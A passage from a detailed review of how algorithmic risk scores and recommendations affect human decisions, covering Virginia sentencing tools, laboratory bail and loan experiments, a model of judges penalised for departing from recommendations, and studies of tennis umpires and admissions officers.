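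According to the abstract of the 2024 article, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for youth. Virginia's legislature wanted to incarcerate fewer nonviolent offenders, and the judges' discretion worked against that goal in three of the four versions. In all four, it protected young defendants from a relative increase in punishment that many people would consider unjust.

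Unlike the New York bail study, this simulation does not estimate crime, because Stevenson and Doleac thought it too speculative to guess what people in jail would have done if released. The simulation therefore cannot show how much public safety, if any, the judges gave up by showing mercy.

### Race

Race is not an input to the score, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Differences in past incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the racial gap in scores.

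Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that adopting the risk assessment tool widened racial disparities statewide, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 12 percent increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the tool was adopted, so higher scores for Black defendants did not necessarily widen the gap. Young defendants faced a greater risk of harsher sentences, because judges had been more lenient with them than sentencing based on the scores would be.

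Judges also used the score differently depending on race. Among defendants without a tick, they were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert a Black defendant than a white one with a similar score and guideline sentence. In the published figures, which combine defendants with and without a tick, Black defendants' sentences were about 27 percent longer than those of other defendants with the same score, and about 12 percent longer after also adjusting for the guideline sentence and the judge. According to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson (Harvard School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021), judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants, but in the working paper that difference was only 1.5 percentage points and could have been chance.

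Racial disparities grew more among the judges who relied on the tool most. Stevenson and Doleac measured the jump at the cutoff for each judge and looked separately at the half with the largest jumps. Among these judges, adoption raised Black defendants' incarceration rate by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', and their sentences became about 17 percent longer. The incarceration estimate is only weakly significant. The measure of responsiveness is also noisy, and these judges may differ from others in ways unrelated to the tool. Stevenson and Doleac call the result a red flag but hesitate to conclude that heavier use of risk scores would generally hurt Black defendants.

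In the main simulation, full compliance with the risk score would have raised Black defendants' relative incarceration by 3.7 points. In the four published versions, the change ranges from a 2.3-point fall to a 3.4-point rise, and none of the four estimates is clearly different from zero. The effect on young defendants is much more consistent.

### Other reasons crime might not have fallen

One rival explanation is that imprisonment causes crime, for example by making it harder to find work afterwards. Locking up more high-risk people might then prevent some crimes now and cause others later. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by comparing defendants just above the cutoff, who got more incarceration, with nearly identical defendants just below it. Those just above were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 percentage points less likely within seven.

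More time behind bars therefore seems to have reduced offending in this group, although the estimated effect is so large that it is hard to believe. Taken literally, it implies that doubling a sentence would eliminate almost all new felony charges over three years. The test also covers only people near the cutoff, so prison might still make the highest-risk defendants more likely to reoffend, as Stevenson and Doleac acknowledge.

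The other possible explanation is that the tool predicts reoffending poorly. Its published AUC is 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. The best model that Stevenson and Doleac could build, using more information and a more flexible method, reached 0.591, and they conclude that the tool is sound. The checklist does predict about as well as the available data allow, but an AUC of 0.579 is low even compared with ordinary pretrial tools. One reason is that everyone who gets a score has been convicted of a similar, fairly minor offense, so their risks are harder to tell apart.

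The score does distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk defendants to some extent. Among defendants who were borderline for a prison sentence, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that about 14 percent of the lowest-scoring third and 27 percent of the highest-scoring third would get a new felony charge within a year if they were free.

Those figures allow a rough calculation of how much crime the tool could have prevented. Relative to defendants in the middle, incarceration rose by about 3 points in the riskiest fifth and fell by about 2 in the safest fifth. For every 1,000 eligible defendants, that means 6 more high-risk people and 4 fewer low-risk people were incarcerated. If the rates of new charges are 27 percent for the first group and 14 percent for the second, 1.6 fewer high-risk people and 0.6 more low-risk people would face new charges, a net drop of about one person per 1,000. This leaves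 out the effect of longer sentences for people who would have been incarcerated anyway. The published estimate for new charges within a year has a margin of error of about 12 per 1,000 in either direction, which is too wide to detect a change this small.

An improvement of that size would have been too small to detect in the data, so the fact that crime did not fall is weak evidence for any particular explanation. Weak prediction and limited use of the tool could both have kept the benefit small, and judges' leniency toward young defendants explains some of the limited use. The evidence that judges favored young defendants is much stronger than the evidence that this is why crime did not fall.

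### Shorter sentences from a tool for longer ones

Under the sex-offender tool, judges could impose longer sentences on high scorers, and they did. Defendants just above the first cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below, and their sentences were about 34 percent longer.

Yet overall, sentences for rape became about 24 percent shorter after adoption compared with other crimes, and incarceration fell by 5 percentage points. Judges must have become more lenient toward low scorers, although the guidelines had not recommended it. The result for sentence length depends heavily on how many years of data are used. In the working paper's checks, the drop shrinks to 12 percent with three years and disappears with nine. The fall in incarceration stays between 3 and 5 percentage points.

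For sexual assault, Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, report that the tool had the opposite effect, with higher incarceration rates and longer sentences. They attribute the difference to how the tool changed the guidelines. For rape, it raised only the top of the recommended range, so a judge could be as lenient as before without departing from the guidelines. For sexual assault, it also raised the bottom, so a lenient judge was more likely to fall outside the range.

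This explains why judges could remain lenient in rape cases, but not why they became more lenient. They may have learned that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought (the belief channel). Stevenson and Doleac doubt this because the tool ranks offenders without estimating their probability of reoffending.

They prefer what they call the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after the offender whose case featured in attack ads in the 1980s. On this account, a judge can point to a low score as a second opinion if the person commits another crime. In the earlier formula, this would lower c_II, the judge's own cost of a bad release. Several judges suggested this explanation in interviews. Judges can lose their jobs over lenient sentences. California voters removed Judge Aaron Persky after he gave a Stanford student six months in jail for sexual assault.

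If low scores protect judges from blame for lenient sentences, risk scores could reduce sentences on average, even though high scores expose judges to more blame. Judges were already giving long sentences to the offenders who seemed most dangerous, so a high score may have changed little in those cases. A low score could let judges be lenient where that had previously seemed too risky.

But the belief channel can also produce a lopsided result. About 96 percent of people convicted of rape were already going to jail or prison, so if the ranking made judges more worried about some offenders and less worried about others, the incarceration rate could fall much further than it could rise. This would not explain the shorter sentences among those still incarcerated, but that part of the finding is less certain.

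The shield explanation therefore remains a conjecture, based on interviews and on an offense with only about 245 convictions a year. Albright tested more directly whether recommendations change judges' incentives, using Kentucky bail cases in which judges already had the score.

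## A laboratory test of whether a score changes the weight people give to risk

Virginia's court records cannot show whether a low score made a judge less worried about an offender or only less worried about criticism, because they don't record what judges believed. An experiment can measure both beliefs and decisions, and Green and Chen ran one in which 2,140 laypeople made mock decisions about bail and about government loans for home improvements. They describe the results as the first direct evidence that a risk score can change how people weigh risk against other aims, in addition to changing their estimate of the risk.

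### Experiments that recorded only decisions

*Evidence-Based Sentencing* (Starr, 2014) had already suggested that a scientific-looking score might lead judges to give risk more weight. Judges know that reoffending is hard to predict, so they may discount their own guesses when they have no score.

In Starr's own experiment, 83 law students sentenced two men for stealing $100,000 worth of jewelry. Robert was a married executive who stole from his company's stores and replaced the jewels with fakes. William was an unemployed 21-year-old who grabbed the jewelry from an open display case on impulse. About half the students also saw risk scores, which were low for Robert and moderate to high for William.

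Of the 43 students without the score, 17 gave Robert the longer sentence and 13 gave it to William. Of the 40 with the score, 8 gave Robert the longer sentence and 23 gave it to William. The score lengthened William's sentence relative to Robert's by about 20 months, a third of the average sentence.

Starr takes this as suggestive evidence that some students began to put more emphasis on reoffending. But the score may only have changed their estimates of the risk.

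Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, ran a similar test with 340 judges. Each judge sentenced one defendant for a drug offense. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and only some judges saw risk information, which was the same for both. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* quotes the results:

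| Probability of jail or prison | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The researchers suggest that judges first treated poverty as a partial excuse, and that the risk information led them to see it as a warning sign. That could mean the judges gave less weight to blame and more to risk. But the researchers also think stereotypes may have led judges to infer a higher risk from the same score when the defendant was poor, which would be a change in their beliefs about risk rather than in the weight they gave it. The judges' sentences alone can't distinguish these explanations.

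### Predicting and deciding

Green and Chen divide a decision into two steps. In the risk-prediction process, a person looks at the facts of a case and forms an estimate, called the perceived risk. In the decision-making process, the person weighs that perceived risk against other aims, such as the defendant's liberty, and chooses what to do. A score that changes the first step works through the belief channel, and one that changes the second works through the objective channel. This gives four scenarios:

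| | Decision-making unchanged | Decision-making changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived risk unchanged** | Scenario 1: as without a score | Scenario 2: objective channel only |
| **Perceived risk changed** | Scenario 3: belief channel only | Scenario 4: both channels |

Green and Chen ruled out Scenario 2 because earlier experiments had shown that scores do change people's estimates. Supporters of risk tools usually assume Scenario 3, in which better predictions lead directly to better-informed decisions. Green and Chen expected Scenario 4.

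### Measuring what people believe

To distinguish Scenarios 3 and 4, researchers need to know how much risk people perceive. They cannot use the score as the measure, because people only partly adopt it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 laypeople to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested if released. On average, seeing a score moved people's estimates 61 percent of the way from what people estimated without it to the score itself.

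When the score was higher than participants' unaided estimates, they moved their estimates 68 percent of the way to it for Black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants. When the score was lower, race made almost no difference. Participants also went above the score in 30 percent of their predictions about Black defendants and 22 percent of those about white defendants. Criminal records seem to explain these higher predictions better than race does. Participants apparently counted a long record twice, once through the score and again in their own judgment.

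On average, participants added nothing useful to the score. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, while the score alone reached 0.807. But they had little information that the score lacked, since the profiles contained only the score's inputs plus race and gender.

For the 2021 experiment, Green and Chen built one score for bail and another for loan default, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant worked on either bail or loans and read short profiles from a pool of 300 real cases.

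The experiment randomly assigned participants to see the score or not, and to make either predictions or decisions. A quarter of them each estimated the risk for 40 people and could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy. The others each decided 30 cases for a flat fee. The score was a percentage, rounded to the nearest 10, and came without a recommendation.

No participant both estimated risk and made decisions, because asking people to estimate risk would draw their attention to it even if they saw no score. Green and Chen therefore used the prediction group's average estimate for each case to approximate the risk perceived by the people who decided that case. They calculated these averages separately for participants who saw the score and those who didn't, with about 18 estimates per case in each condition.

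Suppose the prediction group put a loan applicant's risk at 40 percent without the score and 30 percent with it. Under Scenario 3, people who see the score should reject this applicant about as often as people without it reject applicants they consider a 30 percent risk. If they reject the applicant more often, the score has apparently changed more than their estimate of the risk.

### The statistical model

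The researchers made this comparison across all cases with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a decision. Log-odds are a way of writing a probability, with zero meaning a 50 percent chance. Leaving out some adjustments, the model is:

log-odds of detention or rejection = a + b × r + s × (c + d × r)

Here r is the perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, and s is 1 if the participant saw the score and 0 otherwise. Under Scenario 3, c and d should both be zero. If only c is positive, people detain or reject more often when they see the score, at every level of perceived risk. If d is positive, their decisions respond more strongly to each increase in perceived risk when they see the score. The adjustments allow for harsher participants, cases that attract harsher decisions, and changes over the 30 decisions.

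The model assumes that log-odds rise linearly with perceived risk. It also assumes that people who made decisions had the same average beliefs as people who made predictions under the same conditions. The experiment did not test the second assumption directly.

### More accurate predictions, different decisions

The scores raised the average accuracy of predictions from 0.72 to 0.75 for bail and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans. Average perceived risk fell only slightly in the bail cases, from 40.6 to 38.9 percent. For loans it fell from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, much closer to the 15.3 percent of applicants who defaulted.

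If only beliefs had changed, loan rejections should have fallen sharply. They instead went from 22.1 to 23.1 percent, a difference that could be chance. Detentions fell from 44.5 to 42.1 percent. The fitted model gives these rates at equal perceived risk:

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
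| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

When participants saw the score, they detained fewer of the defendants they considered fairly safe and more of those they considered dangerous. The perceived risk at which they became more likely to detain than release barely changed, from about 46 to 45 percent. In the earlier formula, this means the typical threshold stayed about the same, but decisions depended more strongly on perceived risk.

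For loans, the typical threshold fell from about 69 to 53 percent. In the formula, this corresponds to a default going from about 0.45 to about 0.9 times as bad as a needless rejection. These thresholds are rough estimates because few applicants had a perceived risk that high.

Green and Chen do not know why the settings differed. They suggest that people already think about risk when they consider bail, so the score amplified an existing habit, whereas for loans it introduced a new concern.

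Participants did not seem to notice any change in the weight they gave to risk. Those who had seen a score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk. When bail participants divided 100 points among the aims a judge should consider, they gave about 30 to incapacitation, whether or not they had seen a score. If judges are similar, such a shift would not show up in the written reasons that Wisconsin requires.

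### What the 1.9 and 8.3 percent measure

Green and Chen report that the change in decision-making increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points and reduced government aid by 8.3 percentage points. Both figures compare Scenario 4 with a simulated version of Scenario 3. They simulated Scenario 3 by combining models of the predictions people make with a score and of how people decide without one. They applied these models to more than 4,000 defendants and a similar number of loan applicants.

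Without a score, participants in the loan simulation would reject 22.2 percent of applicants. They would reject 14.9 percent if the score changed only their beliefs, and 23.2 percent if it also changed how they decided, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. Compared with having no score, only one more applicant in 100 would be denied a loan.

In the bail simulation, the gap between Black and white detention rates widened from 5.6 points in Scenario 3 to 7.5 points in Scenario 4, even though detention fell by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants. Decisions also matched outcomes slightly better. Someone mainly concerned about needless detention might therefore welcome the change that Green and Chen present as a harm.

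The 1.9-point figure is also less certain than it looks. The simulation's decision model lets the score directly change how people respond to race, age and criminal record, so greater sensitivity to risk may not explain the whole increase. The simulated trials also leave out the uncertainty in the fitted models. For participants' actual decisions, the paper reports a racial gap of 8.8 points without the score and 10.4 with it, but its detention rates for each race imply a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.6.

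### Could the method have created the shift?

Only the people who made predictions, not those who made decisions, had a financial reason to pay attention to the score. If the people who made decisions paid less attention to it, the analysis is wrong about what they believed. For example, if they still thought a loan applicant was a 38 percent risk when the prediction group's estimate had fallen to 24 percent, their usual caution would look like a new aversion to risk.

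Something similar could have happened with bail. The prediction group rated defendants who had missed court before about 28 points riskier than otherwise similar defendants without the score, and about 20 points riskier with it. If people making decisions ignored this correction and detained the same defendants as before, they would seem about 36 percent more sensitive to each point of perceived risk. The measured increase was about 45 percent. This calculation is rough, but a past missed court date had by far the largest effect on people's estimates.

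Green and Chen reply that the two groups' beliefs would have had to move in opposite directions. Among applicants whose perceived risk fell, nearly half were rejected more often when participants saw the score. But each applicant's rejection rate is based on only about 40 decisions in each condition. If participants had ignored the score, chance alone would have raised the rate for about half of the applicants.

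Other evidence from the loan cases is more convincing. Participants who made decisions clearly used the score, because across applicants, each further 1-point fall in perceived risk went with about 0.4 points fewer rejections. The average fall of 14 points should therefore have reduced rejections by about 6 points, but rejections rose by 1 point. Something else apparently pushed them up by about 7 points. Participants may have become more averse to risk, or they may have used the score to rank applicants while still expecting to reject about one in five.

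The bail result could also arise because a shared score brings people's estimates closer together. Estimates for the same defendant varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Suppose everyone detains any defendant they rate above 45 percent, and individual estimates follow a bell curve. If the average estimate for a defendant is 60 percent, about 75 percent of people will detain. If the standard deviation shrinks to 15 points, 84 percent will. For a defendant with an average estimate of 30 percent, the same change lowers the detention rate from 25 to 16 percent. The experiment found this pattern, and it can occur without anyone changing their threshold.

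Green and Chen consider a related explanation, that the score made people more confident in their estimates. They found no change in self-reported confidence, and they argue that greater confidence would have the same effect as giving risk more weight. But people can agree more without feeling more confident, and closer agreement about risk is a change in belief rather than in objectives. Closer agreement cannot explain why loan rejections rose at every level of perceived risk, so the loan cases provide better evidence of a change in objectives than the bail cases do.

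One way to check would be to ask people for their risk estimates after their last decision, when the question could no longer affect their choices.

### From laypeople to professionals

The participants' decisions affected no one, and nobody would blame them for a bad release. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how a judge would behave, but fear of blame probably did not cause the shift. If the score changed participants' objectives, it probably did so by drawing their attention to risk.

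Green and Chen call the use of laypeople their main limitation. They note that how a question is framed also influences judges and financial professionals, and that laypeople in earlier experiments showed racial biases similar to those of judges who use risk scores. These are good reasons to run the test with judges, but they do not show what the result would be. The basic measurements seem repeatable with laypeople. Green and Chen ran a trial version in December 2019 and again in May 2020, and detention rates for the same 100 defendants had a correlation of 0.97 between the two runs.

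A more recent experiment shows that professionals may barely respond to a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,545 real applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant's predicted chance of admission. The researchers chose at random which of two similarly accurate models' scores the officers would see. The two models gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants. A more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

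The officers' decisions therefore depended little on which score they saw. But every application had a score, so the study cannot show whether having a score changed the weight officers gave to different qualities. Neither experiment included a recommendation with the score, so neither could test whether going against a recommendation makes a mistake worse for the person deciding.

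## A model in which going against the recommendation makes a mistake cost more

Suppose a judge releases two defendants, one in line with a recommendation and one against it, and both commit new crimes. The harm to the public is the same, but the judge may be worse off for the mistake that went against the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess call such preferences recommendation-dependent. They use a mathematical model, with no data on real judges, to work out how these preferences would change decisions and how the designer of a recommendation should respond.

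### Two players with different evidence

The model has two players: a designer, who decides how an algorithm's evidence about a case becomes a recommendation, and the person who decides the case. It covers any choice between a safe action and a risky one, such as whether a doctor should order a test or skip it, but the main example is a judge at a bail hearing.

The judge and the algorithm both have the basic facts, such as the defendant's criminal record. The judge also has private information from the courtroom, while the algorithm draws on patterns in past cases. Events follow this order:

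1. The designer chooses a rule that turns the algorithm's evidence into "release" or "detain".
2. A defendant comes to court, and the rule produces a recommendation.
3. The judge considers it along with the shared facts and the private information, and then decides.
4. The outcome determines what the decision costs the designer and the judge.

In the basic version, the judge sees a recommendation but no score. The judge knows how the rule behind the recommendation works and how reliable it is, and so draws the right conclusion about risk from it. Any harm therefore comes from the judge's objective, not from a misunderstanding of the recommendation.

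The designer's costs are those in the basic threshold rule, and they represent the costs to society. The judge has the same costs, plus an added cost D_I for a needless detention when the recommendation was to release, and D_II for a release that ends in misconduct when the recommendation was to detain.

| Decision | What the defendant does, or would have done, if released | Designer's cost | Judge's cost after "release" | Judge's cost after "detain" |
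|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | No misconduct | c_I | c_I + D_I | c_I |
| Detain | Misconduct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release | No misconduct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release | Misconduct | c_II | c_II | c_II + D_II |

### Two thresholds

Let p be the judge's believed chance of misconduct, including whatever the judge has learned from the recommendation. After a recommendation to release, releasing the defendant has an expected cost of p × c_II, and detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (c_I + D_I). The judge detains when the first is larger, which rearranges to:

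p > (c_I + D_I) / (c_I + c_II + D_I)

After a recommendation to detain, the expected cost of release is p × (c_II + D_II), and the expected cost of detention is (1 − p) × c_I. The judge detains when:

p > c_I / (c_I + c_II + D_II)

If a needless detention costs 1 and a bad release costs 3, as before, and going against the recommendation doubles each cost (D_I = 1 and D_II = 3), two thresholds replace the single threshold of 0.25. The threshold is 2/5, or 0.40, after a recommendation to release, and 1/7, or about 0.14, after a recommendation to detain.

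A recommendation also changes the judge's estimate of p, the probability of misconduct, so we have to separate this effect from the added penalty for a mistake made against the recommendation. Suppose "detain" doubles the judge's estimate of the odds of misconduct, p/(1 − p), and "release" halves it.

| Judge's own estimate | Recommendation | Estimate after hearing it | Decision without extra costs | Decision with extra costs |
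|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Detain | 0.10 | Release | Release |
| 0.12 | Detain | 0.21 | Release | **Detain** |
| 0.20 | Detain | 0.33 | Detain | Detain |
| 0.30 | Release | 0.18 | Release | Release |
| 0.45 | Release | 0.29 | Detain | **Release** |
| 0.60 | Release | 0.43 | Detain | Detain |

For the defendants at 0.20 and 0.30, the recommendation changes the decision by changing the decision-maker's belief about their risk. For the defendants at 0.12 and 0.45, that change in belief is not enough, and the decision changes only because of the extra penalty for a mistake made against the recommendation.

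A second judge might see mistakes as no worse when they go against the recommendation, but trust the recommendation too much, so that "detain" quadruples the judge's estimate of the odds and "release" cuts it to a quarter. This judge would make the same decision as the first for every possible defendant, so no one could tell the two apart from court records.

### Private information that goes unused

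By the designer's costs, the right threshold is 0.25 whatever the recommendation was. Detaining the defendant at a risk of 0.21 has an expected cost of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for release. The judge has real evidence that this person is safer than the algorithm suggests, but that evidence is no longer strong enough to change the decision.

The extra penalties matter most when cases are hard to predict. A judge who is certain what a defendant will do cannot make a mistake, so the penalties are irrelevant. When either decision has a large chance of being wrong, agreeing with the recommendation can become the judge's main concern.

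McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an example in which the judge and the algorithm each have half of the evidence. Each half is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant will fail if the two numbers add up to at least 1. A judge who sees 0.3 and knows nothing else puts the risk at 30 percent. The algorithm recommends detention when its number is above 0.5.

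With costs of 1 and 3, a judge working alone makes mistakes that cost society 375 per 1,000 defendants. A recommendation cuts that to about 188 if the judge has no extra costs, and to about 204 if D_I is 1 and D_II is 3. But if the extra costs are so large that the judge always complies, the cost rises to 500, which is worse than having no recommendation.

These results assume that the judge and the designer agree about the basic costs. If they disagree, extra costs can help. Suppose a judge who fears bad publicity counts a failed release as 9 instead of 3, which lowers the judge's threshold to 0.10. If D_I is 2, a recommendation to release raises the threshold back to 3/12, or 0.25, which is what society wanted.

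### Blame and loss aversion

People might suffer more for a mistake made after going against a recommendation, partly because institutions examine such mistakes more closely. Doctors sued for malpractice must show that they followed accepted practice, which is easier if they did what an algorithm advised. People who review judges' work consider the reasoning in their opinions and may know how the case turned out. A manager who hired a poor worker has less to explain if the candidate did well on every test.

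Blame of this kind would be uneven because needless detentions stay hidden, so D_I may be close to zero while D_II is large. A "detain" recommendation would then lower the judge's threshold, and a "release" recommendation would leave it at 0.25.

In the model, a "release" recommendation makes a needless detention more costly to the judge. The protection that some Virginia judges saw in a low score would instead make a failed release less costly. If "release" halved that cost, c_II, from 3 to 1.5, the threshold would be 1/2.5, which is again 0.40, so decisions alone could not separate these explanations either.

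The other justification is psychological and applies even if no one else observes the judge's decision. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge results against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the reference point is what would have happened if the judge had followed the recommendation.

Suppose losses feel twice as large as gains, and the judge releases someone after the recommendation "detain". If the person commits a crime, the judge is 3 worse off than if they had complied, which feels like 6. If the person does well, the judge has avoided a needless detention, a gain of 1. The judge therefore prefers release only if 6 × p is less than 1 − p, which gives the threshold of 1/7. The same reasoning gives a threshold of 0.40 when the recommendation is "release". In general, if losses count λ times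 as much as gains, D_I equals (λ − 1) × c_I and D_II equals (λ − 1) × c_II.

Loss aversion should therefore move both thresholds, whereas blame would mostly move the one for "detain". This difference is testable, at least if a lenient recommendation doesn't protect anyone from blame.

Some systems also place a burden on judges for any departure from the recommendation, whatever the outcome. Virginia, for example, required a written reason. In a variant of the model that adds a fixed burden of this kind, a judge may follow a recommendation even when certain that it is wrong, which never happens in the main model.

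### What the designer can do

If judges follow one recommendation too readily, the simplest remedy is to issue it less often. When only D_II is positive, judges detain too many people after hearing "detain", so the designer should raise the cutoff for recommending it. The drawback is that judges know the rule, so they take a rarer "detain" as a stronger warning. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the adjustment still helps when the extra costs are small and some technical conditions hold.

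A second remedy is to add a neutral answer, "don't know", for cases in the middle. The table compares society's cost per 1,000 defendants under the two remedies, using the example above.

| What the judge hears | No extra costs | D_I = 1, D_II = 3 | Judge always complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Release" or "detain", cutoff at 0.5 | 188 | 204 | 500 |
| "Release" or "detain", best cutoff | 188 | 204 | 375 |
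| "Release", "detain" or "don't know", best cutoffs | 125 | 132 | 188 |

Moving the cutoff saves less than 1 when the extra costs are moderate. It matters a great deal when the judge always complies, because the recommendation is then effectively the decision. The best cutoff in that case is 0.25, the same as if the algorithm decided alone. For a judge with no extra costs, the best advice can differ from the decision the algorithm would make. A cutoff of 0.5 is better for this judge because it splits the algorithm's evidence evenly and so gives the judge the most information.

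With both extra penalties present, the tool in this example should recommend release less often. When judges follow that recommendation too readily, they release people who go on to fail, which counts as three times as bad as a needless detention.

Adding "don't know" helps in every column, mainly because three answers carry more information than two. When there are no extra costs, this added information accounts for the whole saving of 63. The saving rises to about 72 when the extra costs are moderate and 188 when the judge always complies, because a neutral answer gives the judge no recommendation to go against. For the judge who always complies, the best rule is to say "don't know" in half of all cases.

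McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when the algorithm can give a neutral answer, its designer can always do at least as well as the judge alone or the algorithm alone. If the algorithm says "don't know" every time, judges decide as they would without it. Announcing the algorithm's own decision every time does at least as well as the algorithm alone, because a judge who goes against it despite the added blame or regret for a mistake must have good evidence. Both points depend on the assumption that a mistake made after "don't know" brings no added blame or regret.

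The third remedy applies to courts where judges see the score itself. A high score can feel like a recommendation to detain even when no one has attached one. In the model, adding an explicit recommendation to a full score can only do harm, since it gives the judge no new information. Withholding some of the scores can help.

In a second example, the chance of misconduct is the average of the judge's number and the algorithm's, and both mistakes cost 1, so the right threshold for detention is 0.5. An algorithm's number above 0.5 acts as an implicit recommendation to detain, and with D_II at 1 it lowers the judge's threshold to 1/3. If the algorithm's number is 0.55 and the judge's is 0.25, the true chance is 0.40, so the judge detains even though release would be better. If the algorithm withholds its number whenever it is near 0.5, the judge assumes it is 0.5, estimates the risk at 0.375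 and releases.

Withholding scores also causes some mistakes, but they involve defendants close to the decision threshold, where the wrong choice does little harm. In this example, the best band centered on 0.5 would hide about 41 percent of scores and remove just over half of the harm from D_II. If judges face no extra penalty for mistakes made against the recommendation, however, withholding scores only deprives them of useful information. A court should therefore know that its judges follow scores too readily before it hides any.

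*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), a companion paper, used data on the mistakes people made without help to design recommendation rules for an experiment. One rule brought a modest improvement and another brought a large one, but no one could have told from the data beforehand which would do better.

### Deference that saves effort

People may also follow advice because thinking is work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A correct answer earns a reward r, a wrong one brings a penalty f, and independent work costs effort e. If the AI is right with probability a and the person would be right with probability h, the person accepts when:

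a ≥ h − e / (r + f)

If r and f are both 1 and e is 0.2, the last term is 0.1. This person will accept advice that is right 75 percent of the time even if their own work would be right 80 percent of the time.

The judge in the earlier model has private information but uses too little of it, whereas this person never does the work that would produce any. The two explanations also differ on the effect of higher stakes. Doubling r and f halves the deference that effort causes, but doubling every cost in the recommendation model, including D_I and D_II, does not change either threshold.

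Holstein and colleagues propose paying a bonus for correct independent work. They tested this on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. A second earned 3 pence plus a 3-pence bonus if they chose to classify the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence plus a 6-pence bonus, available only when the AI's confidence was low.

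Participants in the first group accepted the AI's suggestion outright for about 51 percent of images. The share was 13 percent in the group with the fixed bonus and 20 percent in the group with the targeted one. Some participants only appeared to decide independently. In the fixed-bonus group, people chose to solve the image and then gave the AI's answer 45 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the first group, and some said they did this for the money.

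Accuracy was 64.3 percent without a bonus, 63.2 percent with the fixed bonus and 65.3 percent with the targeted one. The paper reports these differences as statistically significant, but with 60 people in each group, gaps of about 1 point could easily be due to chance. The fall in reliance is much too large to be chance, but it is weak evidence for the effort model, because a bonus for declining advice should reduce reliance no matter why people rely on the advice. The experiment did not vary how much effort the task took, and a wrong answer had the same consequence for participants whether or not it went against the AI.

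### Tennis umpires after electronic review

In professional tennis, the consequences of a mistake changed for officials when their calls became subject to review. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. If the call was wrong, the stadium screen showed the error and the officials had to reverse it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's matches played before Hawk-Eye review was introduced with 589 played under it. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could identify mistakes that nobody challenged.

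Reversing an "in" call on review usually just gives the point to the other player. Reversing an "out" call is more troublesome because the call has already stopped play. The umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and that ruling can start another argument. Officials who wanted to avoid this would call more close balls in.

Officials did call close balls in more often. Among balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25 percent. Among balls that landed in by less than 20 mm, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Within matches, officials also shifted their calls away from whichever type of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call.

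The shift toward "in" calls fits the extra trouble that follows a wrong "out" call better than it fits a simple wish to avoid reversals. Under review, players got 34 percent of wrong "in" calls reversed but only 22 percent of wrong "out" calls, so an official trying to minimize reversals would have had reason to call more balls out instead.

Officials may also have learned from the replays that they had been calling too many close balls out, which would be a change in belief. The share of balls within 20 mm of the line that they called in rose from 43 percent before review was introduced to 49 percent afterwards. Almog and colleagues say their design cannot separate such mechanisms. The timing is also a weakness, because nearly all the matches without review came before those with it. When the researchers compared only tournaments observed under both systems, the shift was smaller and could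 have been due to chance.

An early version of the study, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), reported that umpires made fewer mistakes overall and described the results as the first field evidence that AI oversight imposes a psychological burden. In the more cautious November 2026 version, mistakes within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero, and embarrassment is one of several possible causes.

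The study supports the general idea that people change their decisions when the consequences of one kind of mistake change. It does not directly test recommendation-dependent preferences, because officials made their calls before Hawk-Eye's verdict appeared and so had no recommendation to consider.

### Admissions officers and an uncertain score

In the college admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, officers saw scores from one of two models, with no sign that the other model might have scored the applicant differently. The experiment therefore does not test whether a warning such as "don't know" would make people rely more on their own judgment.

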